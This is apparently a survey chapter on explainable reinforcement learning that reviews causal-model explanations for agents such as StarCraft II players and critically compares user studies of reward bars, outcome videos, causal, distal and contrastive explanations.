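A list of predicted consequences doesn't show how one leads to another. Suppose an agent playing StarCraft II builds a supply depot, a structure that lets a player support a larger army. A simulation might show that the agent later trains soldiers and destroys enemy buildings, and reward decomposition would show how much reward destroying those buildings brought. A newcomer to the game still wouldn't know how the depot contributed. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) explain such links with a causal model, which records what affects what in the game, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*.

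### Variables, arrows and actions

A structural causal model has a set of variables, an arrow from each cause to its effect, and an equation that calculates each effect from its causes. The action influence model, a version by Madumal and colleagues, also labels each arrow with an action. The number of depots affects the size of the army, for example, but only when the agent trains soldiers. A variable that several actions can change has a separate equation for each action.

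Madumal and colleagues drew the graph for StarCraft II by hand, after simplifying the game to four actions and nine variables:

| Action | Causes | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Workers | Supply depots |
| Build barracks | Workers | Barracks |
| Train an army unit | Supply depots, barracks | Army units |
| Attack | Number, health and location of army units; location of the enemy | Enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed |

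The two variables for destroyed units and buildings have no outgoing arrows. They are the reward variables, where every chain ends.

The graph shows which variables affect which others, and the program learns by how much. It stores the agent's experience during training and fits the equations to that experience by regression. A step in which the agent builds a depot updates only the depot equation. Madumal and colleagues aim for equations just good enough to explain particular decisions, and argue that a person can specify the direction of the arrows far more easily than a program can learn a model of the whole environment.

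### From the action to the reward

To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. The chain runs from depots to army units, then to destroyed enemy units and buildings. In a large graph it could be much longer, so the program keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves, which make up the whole chain in this example.

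For "why not build barracks?", the program needs a second chain. By definition, it leaves the causes of the foil at their present values, uses the equations to calculate what would follow, and reports where the two chains differ. The paper gives these values for its example:

| Variable | Actual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Army units | 22 | 22 |
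| Enemy units destroyed | 10 | 10 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of depots differs. The program's explanation is that building a depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

These values don't follow from the definition. Building barracks should raise the number of barracks, but that number stays at 2. It shouldn't affect the number of depots, which rises from 1 to 3. Madumal and colleagues also describe the counterfactual values informally as the best conditions for choosing the foil, which fits the table better. On that reading, already having three depots is a condition under which the agent would build barracks, not a consequence of building them. Both columns also end in the same rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what the agent would have lost.

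A real forward simulation could show this. Suppose the army has 22 units, the most that one depot supports, and the two barracks could train ten more if there were room. A second depot would bring the army to 32, while a third barracks would leave it at 22. The agent could answer, "With another depot I can train ten more units, but another barracks would add none until I have room for more units."

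Linear regression would struggle to produce that answer because a linear equation adds a fixed number of units for each extra barracks, whether or not the army has reached its limit. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that linearity is a strong assumption for StarCraft II.

### Actions that make later actions possible

Building a depot or barracks earns the agent no reward unless it later trains soldiers and attacks. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, adds such later actions to the explanation. They had asked 30 people to explain in their own words how StarCraft II agents behaved. In the 240 explanations, references to time, such as what the agent would do next, were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of its situation.

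Psychologists use the term "opportunity chain" for a sequence in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes ice possible the next day, and the ice causes an accident. A list of an action's immediate outcomes leaves out the second link. Building barracks immediately results in one more building and less money, so it looks like a waste. A longer roll-out would include training soldiers and attacking, but users would have to infer that the training required the barracks.

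In one example, the agent trains a marine and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. Under the earlier method, the answer would be that training gives the agent more army units so that it can destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. The distal answer adds that training a marine enables an attack and that the army is below its "optimal number 18", although the accompanying text gives an actual value of 10 and a counterfactual value of 5.

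The researchers train a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, on the agent's past states and actions to predict the later action. The answer includes the predicted action only if it lies on the causal chain of the present one. The network learns which action usually comes next, not whether that action would be impossible without the present one. The claim that one action "enables" another therefore depends on the causal graph, which a person drew.

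The second change concerns the agent's own reasons. The researchers concede that their equations describe the environment, so the earlier answers explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. They now train a small decision tree to imitate the agent, with as many leaves as there are actions. To produce a contrast, the program moves the state just past a threshold in the tree. For example, an agent with three barracks builds a depot, but at 1.99 barracks the tree predicts that it would build barracks. The answer calls the value "optimal", which is misleading because the threshold marks where the choice changes.

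The program then removes every variable in the tree that isn't on the causal chain. In one case the tree selects a depot because there are four army units and one barracks. The explanation includes only the army units, because the chain from depots to rewards doesn't pass through the barracks. But if the agent did base its choice on the number of barracks, the program has removed a true reason, even though the causal model of the game is correct.

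### What the accuracy figures measure

Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The program calculates how much each equation would change its variable, then predicts the action whose equation gives the largest change. The table shows the best result from three kinds of regression, alongside the result from the later paper's decision tree.

| Task | Number of actions | Equations | Decision tree |
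|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The result for StarCraft II is impressive, but the test doesn't measure whether the equations predict the next state correctly, which a forward simulation needs. The test assumes that the agent prefers whichever action changes a variable most, for better or worse. On the grid, stepping into a trap might change a variable more than stepping away from it, so even perfect equations could predict the wrong action. The size of a change also depends on the units, and the printed procedure doesn't put the variables on a common scale.

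The tree predicts better in every task, as expected of a model trained to copy the agent. Scores are lowest in Bipedal Walker, which has continuous actions. Madumal and colleagues say their model can't handle such actions accurately.

### Learning the graph from experience

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, remove the need for a hand-drawn graph and allow continuous actions. A person still chooses the variables. The program draws an arrow from a present variable or action to a later variable if the first helps predict the second once all the other present variables and actions are known.

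A neural network then learns each equation and gives every cause a weight that depends on the action's numerical value. The graph for an action includes only the arrows whose weight is above a threshold, so the program doesn't need separate data for every setting of an engine. To explain a decision, the program simulates the most likely path under the agent's policy and traces the arrows from the action to the rewards. On our grid, the most likely path would again leave out the traps.

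In Lunar Lander, with continuous control of two engines, the learned causal chain runs from the engines to the rocket's speeds, and then to its angle and its distance from the landing site. In a StarCraft II task where the agent earns a point for each new marine, the learned graph recovers several rules of the game. The agent builds depots because barracks require one and because the number of depots caps the number of marines.

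Yu and colleagues also built a small test environment with misleading correlations, where they knew the true graph. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% when using the network's weights without the independence tests. In StarCraft II, leaving out the tests produced false reasons, such as the claim that the number of depots naturally grows with time.

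The learned graph was also missing an arrow that any player would draw, from the number of workers to the amount of money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent not having experimented enough with building workers. Similarly, the graph for Lunar Lander had no arrows leading to the variable for whether the rocket was at rest. They conclude that resting wasn't important to the agent, but this doesn't follow, because the agent may have been trying to land and rest in data that contained too few examples for the test to detect what caused it.

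*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) argues that arrows tied to single actions stop being useful when many units act at once. For instance, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base only restates those units' purpose. The paper's graph connects quantities chosen by experts, such as the number of units of each type, and its arrows are not tied to actions. For each pair of quantities, a statistical model estimates how a higher value of one changes the other while the rest stay the same. An arrow remains if at least 97.5% of the estimates for that pair have the same sign.

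This took about half a second for a small strategy game with 14 variables, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for two methods based on independence tests. The graphs predicted the agents' actions with 86% to 91% accuracy in four tasks and were more accurate than an ordinary decision tree in three of them. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only situations in which the graph contained some cause for the action, so the figures exclude the cases it couldn't explain.

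Zhang and colleagues' estimates are causal only if the model includes everything that affects both of the variables an arrow connects. They added elapsed time because quantities that rise at the same stage of a game can otherwise seem to cause each other. But in their main strategy game, the variables count units without recording where they are. An army's position could affect both its own losses and the enemy's, so it is doubtful that the estimates for that game are causal.

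### When the graph is wrong

A wrong arrow can fit the data very well. In the original version of the grid, a monster chases the agent once the agent enters the trap area. Suppose a developer believes that the forest hides the agent and draws an arrow from forest tiles to safety from the monster. Runs through the forest never enter the trap area, so the regression would link more forest tiles to fewer encounters. Asked why it went Up, the agent would answer, "To have more cover, because the goal is to avoid the monster." In fact, the agent only loses points in the forest. The 30-step detour, which avoids both the forest and the traps, would reveal the mistake, because the monster wouldn't appear there either.

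*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured how wrong graphs affect a different kind of explanation, which assigns credit to a model's inputs. The tests corrupted 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows. Removing or reversing true arrows made the explanations worse, but adding false ones did little harm. False arrows may do more harm in explanations that trace causal chains. A regression can give a false arrow a weight close to zero, but the program of Madumal and colleagues follows every arrow whatever its weight, so the false reason would still appear in the answer.

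In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to each of the agent's actions and observe how the total reward changes. Because the shifts are random, no hidden factor can cause both the shift and the reward, so the experiment provides better evidence than correlations would. The method then learns a single summary of the states and actions that captures what causes the reward to change. They used it to find biases and failures in agents that balance a pendulum or play table tennis with a robot arm. The method explains why a policy succeeds or fails overall, so a user who wants a comparison with a particular foil would need a different one.

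### A correct graph of the wrong thing

Even a perfect graph of the environment may not contain the agent's reason for an action. A causal model of the present grid would correctly link Right to the traps, but an explanation based on that link would not be sound for the agent trained on the old map, because that agent's values include no traps. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit for their own graphs, which they present as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning.

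Yu and colleagues narrow the gap between the causal model and the agent's policy by training some of their agents on data simulated by the causal model later used to explain them. If the model wrongly predicts that a route is long, the agent trains on that error too, and the explanation can include it. These agents did nearly as well as those trained with denser models that are harder to explain. But the policy is still a separate network that doesn't use the causal graph to choose actions, and it may have learned something else from the same data.

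*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) instead models the computation that produces the policy. Its graph links parts of the Markov decision process, such as features of the state, to true-or-false variables for whether the policy picks a given action in a given state. An algorithm removes the irrelevant parts and searches the rest for sets of causes. The method suits a planner that calculates its policy from a known model. A network trained by trial and error never carried out that calculation, so the graph would explain how someone could have derived its policy, which may differ from how the network learned it.

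## What people prefer and what they learn from the answers

An explanation can give an agent's true reasons without helping the reader understand the agent, so researchers have to test with people whether it helps. They have used three kinds of measure. They ask people which explanation they prefer, ask them to rate their satisfaction or trust, or give them a task that requires some understanding of the agent, such as predicting its next action or ranking its priorities.

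People may prefer an explanation that is less useful for predicting what the agent will do. On the grid, someone might prefer "I go Up because it is safer" to a table of probabilities, then wrongly predict that the agent would still go Up if the risk of a trap on the Right route were only 1%, which would make Right the better route. The table would have been less pleasant to read but more useful for that prediction.

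### The 2018 pilot

Van der Waa and colleagues measured only preference. In a pilot survey, they showed 82 people pairs of written explanations for the grid with the forest, the traps and the monster. Some explanations covered only the next action and others the whole policy. Participants picked the one in each pair that most helped them understand the agent. They then reported what had guided their choices: length, amount of information, a focus on actions or on strategy, and near or distant consequences. They preferred explanations that dealt with strategy and gave ample information.

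The survey didn't test understanding, because participants didn't have to predict a move or say what the agent was trying to avoid. The result also depends on people's own accounts of their choices, since the paper doesn't report how often they picked the explanations about strategy. The researchers prepared the examples, so participants never asked their own questions or saw a bad answer caused by a faulty classifier.

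Van der Waa and colleagues also caution that the best next step on this grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial. People might prefer such an explanation when a single move puzzles them. A better argument for explaining strategies, independent of the survey, is that an agent can often undo a single step.

### Outcome videos and reward bars

To test understanding directly, Amitai and colleagues trained three highway agents with the same penalty for crashing but different rewards for speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-most lane. One agent, for example, earned 8 points for the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants looked at each agent in four situations and then judged which of two habits it prioritized.

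In the first study, each person saw one kind of explanation for all three agents: COViz videos of the outcomes of two actions, bars showing the expected reward of each type, or both. A control group saw only a summary of the agent's driving. In the second study, each person saw all three kinds of explanation, one per agent, and then ranked them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 115 people in the first study and 49 in the second.

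| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study | Satisfaction out of 7, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested | 5.40 | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 | 5.04 |

The combination did significantly better than either method alone in both studies, and better than the summary in the first. The difference between videos and bars was not significant in either study. In the second study the combination was always shown last, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have that problem and gave almost the same scores.

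In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos first, although the videos had the lowest score, and 53% ranked the combination last.

A score of 42% is probably better than guessing, which would give 33% if each question had three possible answers. Amitai and colleagues describe each question as a choice between two habits, but the questionnaire from a closely related experiment by Septon and colleagues has a third answer, that the agent "cares about both the same". The two experiments share team members, the wording of the question and the reward settings of three highway agents, so both probably offered the third answer. That would fit Amitai and colleagues' description of both single methods as better than random. With only two answers, guessing would give 50%, and every group except the combined one would be below it.

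However, the third answer was never correct, because none of these three agents had equal rewards for two habits. Someone who assumed that every agent had a preference and guessed between the other two answers would get 50%. Someone who chose "both the same" whenever they were unsure would get those questions wrong. Scores of 40% to 48% are therefore weak evidence that either method taught people much by itself. The difference between these scores and the 63% or 64% for the combination is stronger evidence, because every group answered the same questions.

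It is less clear why the combination worked. According to a caption in the paper, the bars shown alone covered only the action the agent chose, while the combined version also had bars for the alternative. If so, part of the gain may have come from comparing the two sets of bars, which people could have done without the videos.

The gain was largest for an agent whose two strongest preferences were for the right-most lane and for changing lanes. These are hard to tell apart on video, because a car has to change lanes to reach the right-most one. Amitai and colleagues also repeated the study with situations drawn at random from the agents' driving. The explanation methods did not differ significantly when these situations were informative, but only the combination did better than chance when they were less informative.

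### What people learn from reward bars

Septon and colleagues showed participants either typical situations or decisive ones, where the choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward. Half of the groups saw still images with reward bars, while the others watched videos without the bars. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people who judged four highway agents and 159 who judged three agents playing Pacman.

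The bars improved people's judgements of the agents' priorities in both settings. Showing decisive situations without bars helped in Pacman but not on the highway. Adding decisive situations to the bars gave no significant further benefit in either setting.

Some preferences remained hard to detect. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Only 18% of the people who watched typical videos identified the stronger preference, compared with 44% of those who saw bars for typical situations and 55% of those who saw bars for decisive ones. For a Pacman agent that slightly preferred eating blue ghosts to eating normal pills, only 31% of the best group identified the preference, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

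The Pacman result also has a circularity problem. The rewards alone did not determine what an agent preferred, because the maze contains far more pills than ghosts. Septon and colleagues therefore worked out the correct answers from each agent's actions and its separate action values, and the bars display those same values. People who saw the bars were thus seeing some of the evidence used to set the correct answers. Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well.

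In Pacman, the bars also covered only the action the agent chose, so their benefit did not come from a contrast with a foil. In the highway task, people saw bars for every available action.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) gave people a harder task. They built a small strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. At each point, 124 people without training in AI predicted the target, then saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

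People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the two groups that saw bars and compared them with the two that didn't, the bars had a significant effect. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed something that the agent's behaviour didn't show. The agent expected to be penalised for attacking its own side, even though it never did so when it had another option. This expectation was left over from random moves in training, because the agent had learned by Sarsa. These ordinary users had found the weakness that Juozapaitis and colleagues warn about.

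The predictions were much less encouraging. They didn't improve over the 14 decision points, and no explanation was best at every point. At two points where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these two points, everyone who had only the bars was wrong. At four easy points, at least 75% of the control group was right without any explanation.

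At three other points, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. One control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. At every decision point, using both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a disproportionately high cognitive load.

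So the group that described the agent best was sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. To describe the agent well, people need to understand its general aims, but to predict its actions they also have to weigh those aims in a particular situation. The bars showed the result of that weighing for the previous decision, but participants had to do it themselves for the next one.

### Causal chains, later actions and dangers

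Explanations in words are easier to read than a set of bars, and several studies have tested whether people learn from them. Madumal and colleagues split 120 people equally among four groups. Three groups could ask why a StarCraft II agent had or hadn't taken an action, and the fourth saw the game without explanations. Of the three groups that could ask, one received causal explanations that linked the action to the agent's goal, one received a more detailed version, and one was told only which variable the action was likely to increase.

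Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, with 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know". The average scores out of 16 were 10.90 with causal explanations, 10.20 with the detailed version, 8.97 with the single variable and 8.53 with no explanation. Only the simpler causal explanations were significantly better than either the single variable or no explanation. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", people who saw causal explanations made, on average, about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight than people who saw none.

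The weaker explanation also gave a consequence. For building a supply depot, that would be having more depots. The causal explanation added the aim of destroying enemy units and buildings, and people seem to have benefited from knowing the purpose of the immediate consequence. The study doesn't show whether the contrast with a foil helped, since participants chose freely between "why" and "why not" questions.

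People rated the causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and more sufficient in detail than the single variable. They also predicted the agent better, but didn't report understanding it significantly better. Trust didn't differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust the agent, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

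*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compares those causal explanations with a distal version, which also names a later action that the present one makes possible. Ninety people each took part in three scenarios, receiving no explanations in one, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the remaining one. In two of the scenarios, participants watched clips of an agent that fought an enemy or rescued a missing unit, and predicted its next action. In the other scenario, they helped the agent build a series of structures that led to an elite unit, and chose their own next action.

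People given distal explanations were right 60% of the time in the fighting scenario, 80% in the rescue scenario and 81% in the cooperative task. Without explanations, they were right 38%, 62% and 46% of the time, and all three differences were significant. Guessing among the three actions would have given 33%. Distal explanations were significantly better than causal ones only in the cooperative task, where people given causal explanations were right 50% of the time.

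The cooperative result makes sense because people had to prepare for what the agent would do next, and the distal explanation included that information. Ratings were consistent with performance. In the cooperative task, about 40% of people gave the distal explanation the top mark on each of four scales, compared with about 20% for the causal one. In the rescue task, neither performance nor ratings differed significantly.

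*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of the influence predictors, which measure how strongly each source of reward affects a state. 81 people watched an agent in a small grid and predicted whether it would go up or down to reach its goal. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers arranged the first round so that everyone's prediction was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, either alone or with an explanation, a heat map of the agent's values, or the average value of each path. Only their predictions in the next two rounds counted towards the results.

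| What participants saw | Both predictions correct | Called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation from influence predictors | 86% | 81% |
| Average value of each path | 67% | 48% |
| Heat map of values | 63% | 32% |
| Correct answer only | 55% | not applicable |

The explanation group did significantly better than just one other group, the one that saw only the correct answer. The groups were small, with 18 of 21 people succeeding in the explanation group and 11 of 20 in the answer-only group. With one fewer success in the explanation group, the difference would not have been significant by the usual standard.

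Even so, the result illustrates why numbers make poor explanations. Average values of 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down show only that the agent prefers going up, whereas people can use a sentence about dangerous blue obstacles to know what to look for next time. In their comments, 71% of the people who received such sentences reasoned with the kind of information in them, compared with 28% of those who received average values and 21% of those who received heat maps.

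### The studies side by side

The table also includes the study of robot routes by Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, because its explanations compare the consequences of whole plans.

| Study | Domain | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | Grid with traps and a monster | 82 | Choose the more helpful explanation | Pairs of prepared examples | Preference for strategy and ample information; no test of understanding |
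| Amitai and colleagues, first study | Highway | 115 | Rank the agent's priorities | Summary, videos, bars, or videos and bars | 31%, 42%, 45% and 64% correct |
| Amitai and colleagues, second study | Highway | 49 | Rank the agent's priorities, then the explanations | Videos, bars, or both | 40%, 48% and 63% correct; most ranked the combination last |
| Septon and colleagues | Highway | 127 | Rank the agent's priorities | Typical or decisive situations, with or without bars | Bars helped; decisive situations made no significant difference |
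| Septon and colleagues | Pacman | 159 | Rank the agent's priorities | The same four conditions | Bars helped; decisive situations helped only without bars |
| Anderson and colleagues | Small strategy game | 124 | Predict the target; describe the agent | Neither, saliency maps, bars, or both | Both together improved descriptions; no method was best for predictions |
| Sukkerd and colleagues | Robot routes in a building | 99 | Judge whether a plan is the best available | Plan alone, or with alternatives and trade-offs | Odds of a correct judgement 3.8 times as high with trade-offs |
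| Madumal and colleagues | StarCraft II | 120 | Predict the next action | None, single variable, causal, or detailed causal | Causal beat none and single variable; no significant effect on trust |
| *Distal Explanations* | Three StarCraft II scenarios | 90 | Predict or choose the next action | None, causal, or distal | Distal beat none in all three, but causal only in the cooperative task |
| *Experiential Explanations* | Small grid | 81 | Predict the direction twice | Correct answer only, heat map, average values, or influence predictors | Influence predictors significantly better only than the correct answer alone |

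The scores aren't comparable across rows because the tasks and chance levels differ. As in the study of robot routes, it is also hard to separate the effect of an explanation's form from the effect of how much information it contains.

### When the explanation contains the answer

Performance tests can also make an explanation seem better than it is. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that counterfactual explanations often include the answer to a prediction question, so people don't have to think. Suppose a user learns that the grid agent would go Right if there were no traps. Asking what it would do without traps then tests only whether the user read the explanation.

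The small grid with coloured shapes comes close to this. Its explanations named the dangerous shape, and the later rounds mainly required people to remember it. This still helps, because a user who knows what the agent avoids can predict more than one who doesn't. But the task doesn't show whether people could have predicted the agent's choice between a short route near a danger and a long route away from it.

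Madumal and colleagues designed a better test, in which participants made eight predictions. Four involved causal chains that participants had already seen, but with different numbers. The other four required them to combine chains from separate examples, so repeating an earlier explanation wasn't enough. Participants did slightly worse on those four.

Studies can also avoid giving away the answer by asking people what caused a failure, provided the explanation doesn't name the cause. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people, of whom 37 received explanations and 33 did not. Participants had to identify which features of the agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected or undesirable. The trial also measured satisfaction, trust and cognitive load. It didn't include any other kind of explanation, so it can't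 show whether predicted consequences work better than, say, a saliency map.

### Liking an answer without learning from it

The gap between preference and performance is clearest in Amitai and colleagues' second study, but it also appears in others. In their first study, people who saw only the summary had the lowest scores and the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. Septon and colleagues found that reward bars made people more accurate in the highway environment without making them more satisfied or more confident.

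Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the first COViz study, people who saw only the videos rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5 and were right 42% of the time. People who saw both videos and bars were about as confident, at 4.03, but were right 64% of the time.

Some of this may come from how the studies collect ratings. A person who sees only one kind of explanation has nothing to compare it with, so similar ratings across groups don't show that people would find the explanations equally good if they saw them side by side. When people did compare them, the effort needed to understand each one seems to have mattered a lot. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me", and another found that video was always easy to understand. Amitai and colleagues suspect that mental overload explains the combination's low ranking.

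People may also need to find out whether their predictions were right before they can tell how useful an explanation is. In the small grid, participants saw the correct answer after every prediction, and those who called their explanation useful also tended to predict correctly. Someone who never learns the answers can judge an explanation only by how clear it seems. This is a plausible reason for the gap, but none of these experiments tested it by giving feedback to only some participants.

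The 2018 pilot had no such feedback. Its participants judged what helped them without ever using what they had learned, so their preference for ample information might change if they were tested. That preference also seems to conflict with the COViz rankings, where the explanation with the most information came last. The two findings may still be compatible, since a longer paragraph is easier to take in than a video with a bar chart beside it.

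More trust isn't always better. An explanation that raises trust in an agent about to drive into a trap has failed. The survey for the influence predictors asked whether the explanations let people judge when to trust the agent and when not to, which is a better question than how much they trust it. Those explanations had the highest average on every scale except this one.

A stronger test would compare trust with how the agent performs. *xSRL* (2024) has a suitable setting, in which 270 participants watched an agent under attack fail without a safety mechanism and succeed with one, then answered questions about both versions. In such a setting, a good explanation should lower trust in the unprotected agent and raise it in the protected one.

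*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design that measures preference and performance in the same people. Its 29 participants predict an agent's next move without an explanation and then with one, and they also choose the more helpful of two explanations. The explanations come from several automatic methods and a human expert, and participants judge whether each contains made-up statements. Researchers can then check whether the explanation people choose is also the one that improves their predictions.

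Developers may find that the most informative answer is the one people least want to read. Amitai and colleagues suggest letting users reveal the information gradually, and Anderson and colleagues propose giving explanations on demand, so that people who don't need them aren't slowed down. On the grid, the system could first show the 14% risk of a trap, and show the reward bars only if the user asks for them. This should reduce the effort, but it relies on people knowing when they need more information. In Madumal and colleagues' study, participants could ask as many questions as they liked, and those who asked more did not predict the agent any better.

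## Contrastive answers compared with complete ones

Few user studies isolate the effect of the contrast. In the COViz experiments, the groups also differed in how much information they saw, and in van der Waa and colleagues' pilot, people only chose between prepared examples. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) ran a cleaner test, giving people either a contrastive answer or a complete one about the same behaviour, and found that the contrast never significantly helped.

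### Predicting moves in a maze

Participants predicted the next move of a player called Bob in a 20 × 20 maze with some blocked squares. Bob could move in four directions or stay put. The maze appeared next to a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions about Bob's position and the obstacles around him. Each branch ended in a leaf that gave the answer.

In the complete version, every leaf gave a move. The contrastive version gave a move only on leaves where Bob would act differently from another player, Alice, and had "same as Alice" on the others. Participants had already memorised Alice's rule, which is to stay put if an obstacle is in the way, and otherwise to go up if her vertical position is below 10 and down if it isn't. In a check halfway through the contrastive questions, 98% remembered it.

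The researchers compared small trees, with four or five leaves, and large ones, with nine or ten, in all four combinations. A contrastive tree isn't always smaller than a complete one. If Bob always chose up, for example, the complete tree would need only one leaf, but the contrastive tree would have to separate the squares where Alice also goes up from those where she doesn't.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who couldn't answer the practice questions correctly within two tries. The remaining 51 each answered eight questions, one for every combination of sizes with each kind of tree. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so the main measure was response time, adjusted for each person's average.

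| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference (p = 0.68) | No significant difference (p = 0.23) | 84% | 92% |
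| Large | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.00007) | No significant difference (p = 0.11) | 90% | 80% |

The response-time result with two large trees is significant whether p is 0.007, as in the paper's main text, or 0.00007, as in its appendix. The appendix value matches the printed test statistic.

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but with about 50 people in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points. People were no faster with a small contrastive tree than with a complete tree twice its size, although this was the comparison most favorable to contrastive answers.

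### Why the contrast may have slowed people down

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort, although they allow for other causes. For example, if Bob is at vertical position 6 and the tree leads to "same as Alice", the participant has to recall that Alice goes up from there and check that the square above is free. Alice's rule has three possible results, which bring the total for a small contrastive tree to seven or eight. A large complete tree has nine or ten, so the real saving was much less than half.

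A result in the appendix counts against part of this explanation. About half of the contrastive questions led to "same as Alice" and the rest led directly to a move. If people lost time applying her rule, they should have been slower on the first kind. The appendix lists a test of "contrast reference impact", which presumably compares the two kinds, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.60). People may instead have lost time on every contrastive question because they had to be ready to use the rule.

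The appendix also reports that tree size had a clear effect for contrastive trees (p = 0.000004), but its effect for complete trees was not significant after correction for multiple tests. If these tests also concern response time, a long answer slows people down more when it is contrastive.

The experiment provides less evidence about answers that compare consequences. The trees describe only Bob's actions, and he had no expected gains to describe because the researchers generated his policy from random rules instead of training him to reach a goal. The researchers also chose the contrast themselves. Participants had no reason to expect Bob to behave like Alice, so his departures from her rule didn't answer a question they had.

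A more basic difference is that the complete tree already contained everything in the contrastive one, so the contrast could only save effort. A contrast between consequences can also add a missing reason. On the grid, even a complete account of the Up route wouldn't mention the traps, because they are on the other route. A user who wants to know why the agent didn't go Right needs the comparison, however long it is.

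### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Contrastive answers did better than full ones in a study by Michael Winikoff, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026). Its agents work from programmed beliefs, desires and intentions instead of learning from rewards. They follow a tree of goals and actions, from which the system can read their reasons. A full explanation lists the goals behind an action, the conditions that made it possible and the preferences used to choose between the options. A contrastive explanation keeps only the reasons that help explain why the agent rejected the foil.

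For example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who has a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the user asks why it didn't fetch a colleague's card instead, only two parts remain: the agent has its own card, and it prefers to use that one.

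Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter the contrastive answers were. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive one stayed about the same, so the difference kept growing as full explanations got longer.

He then tested the explanations on people. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses and excluded the rest because of failed attention checks or inconsistent answers about trust. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and the third received none. Everyone read about three decisions by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, participants saw both the full and the contrastive explanation for each decision and chose the one they preferred.

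| Decision | Reason in the contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts by taking ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| The robot mixes the ingredients by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
| The drone agrees to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
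| The drone gives supplies to a rescuer | It has reached the rescuer with the supplies, which it hasn't delivered yet | No significant preference |
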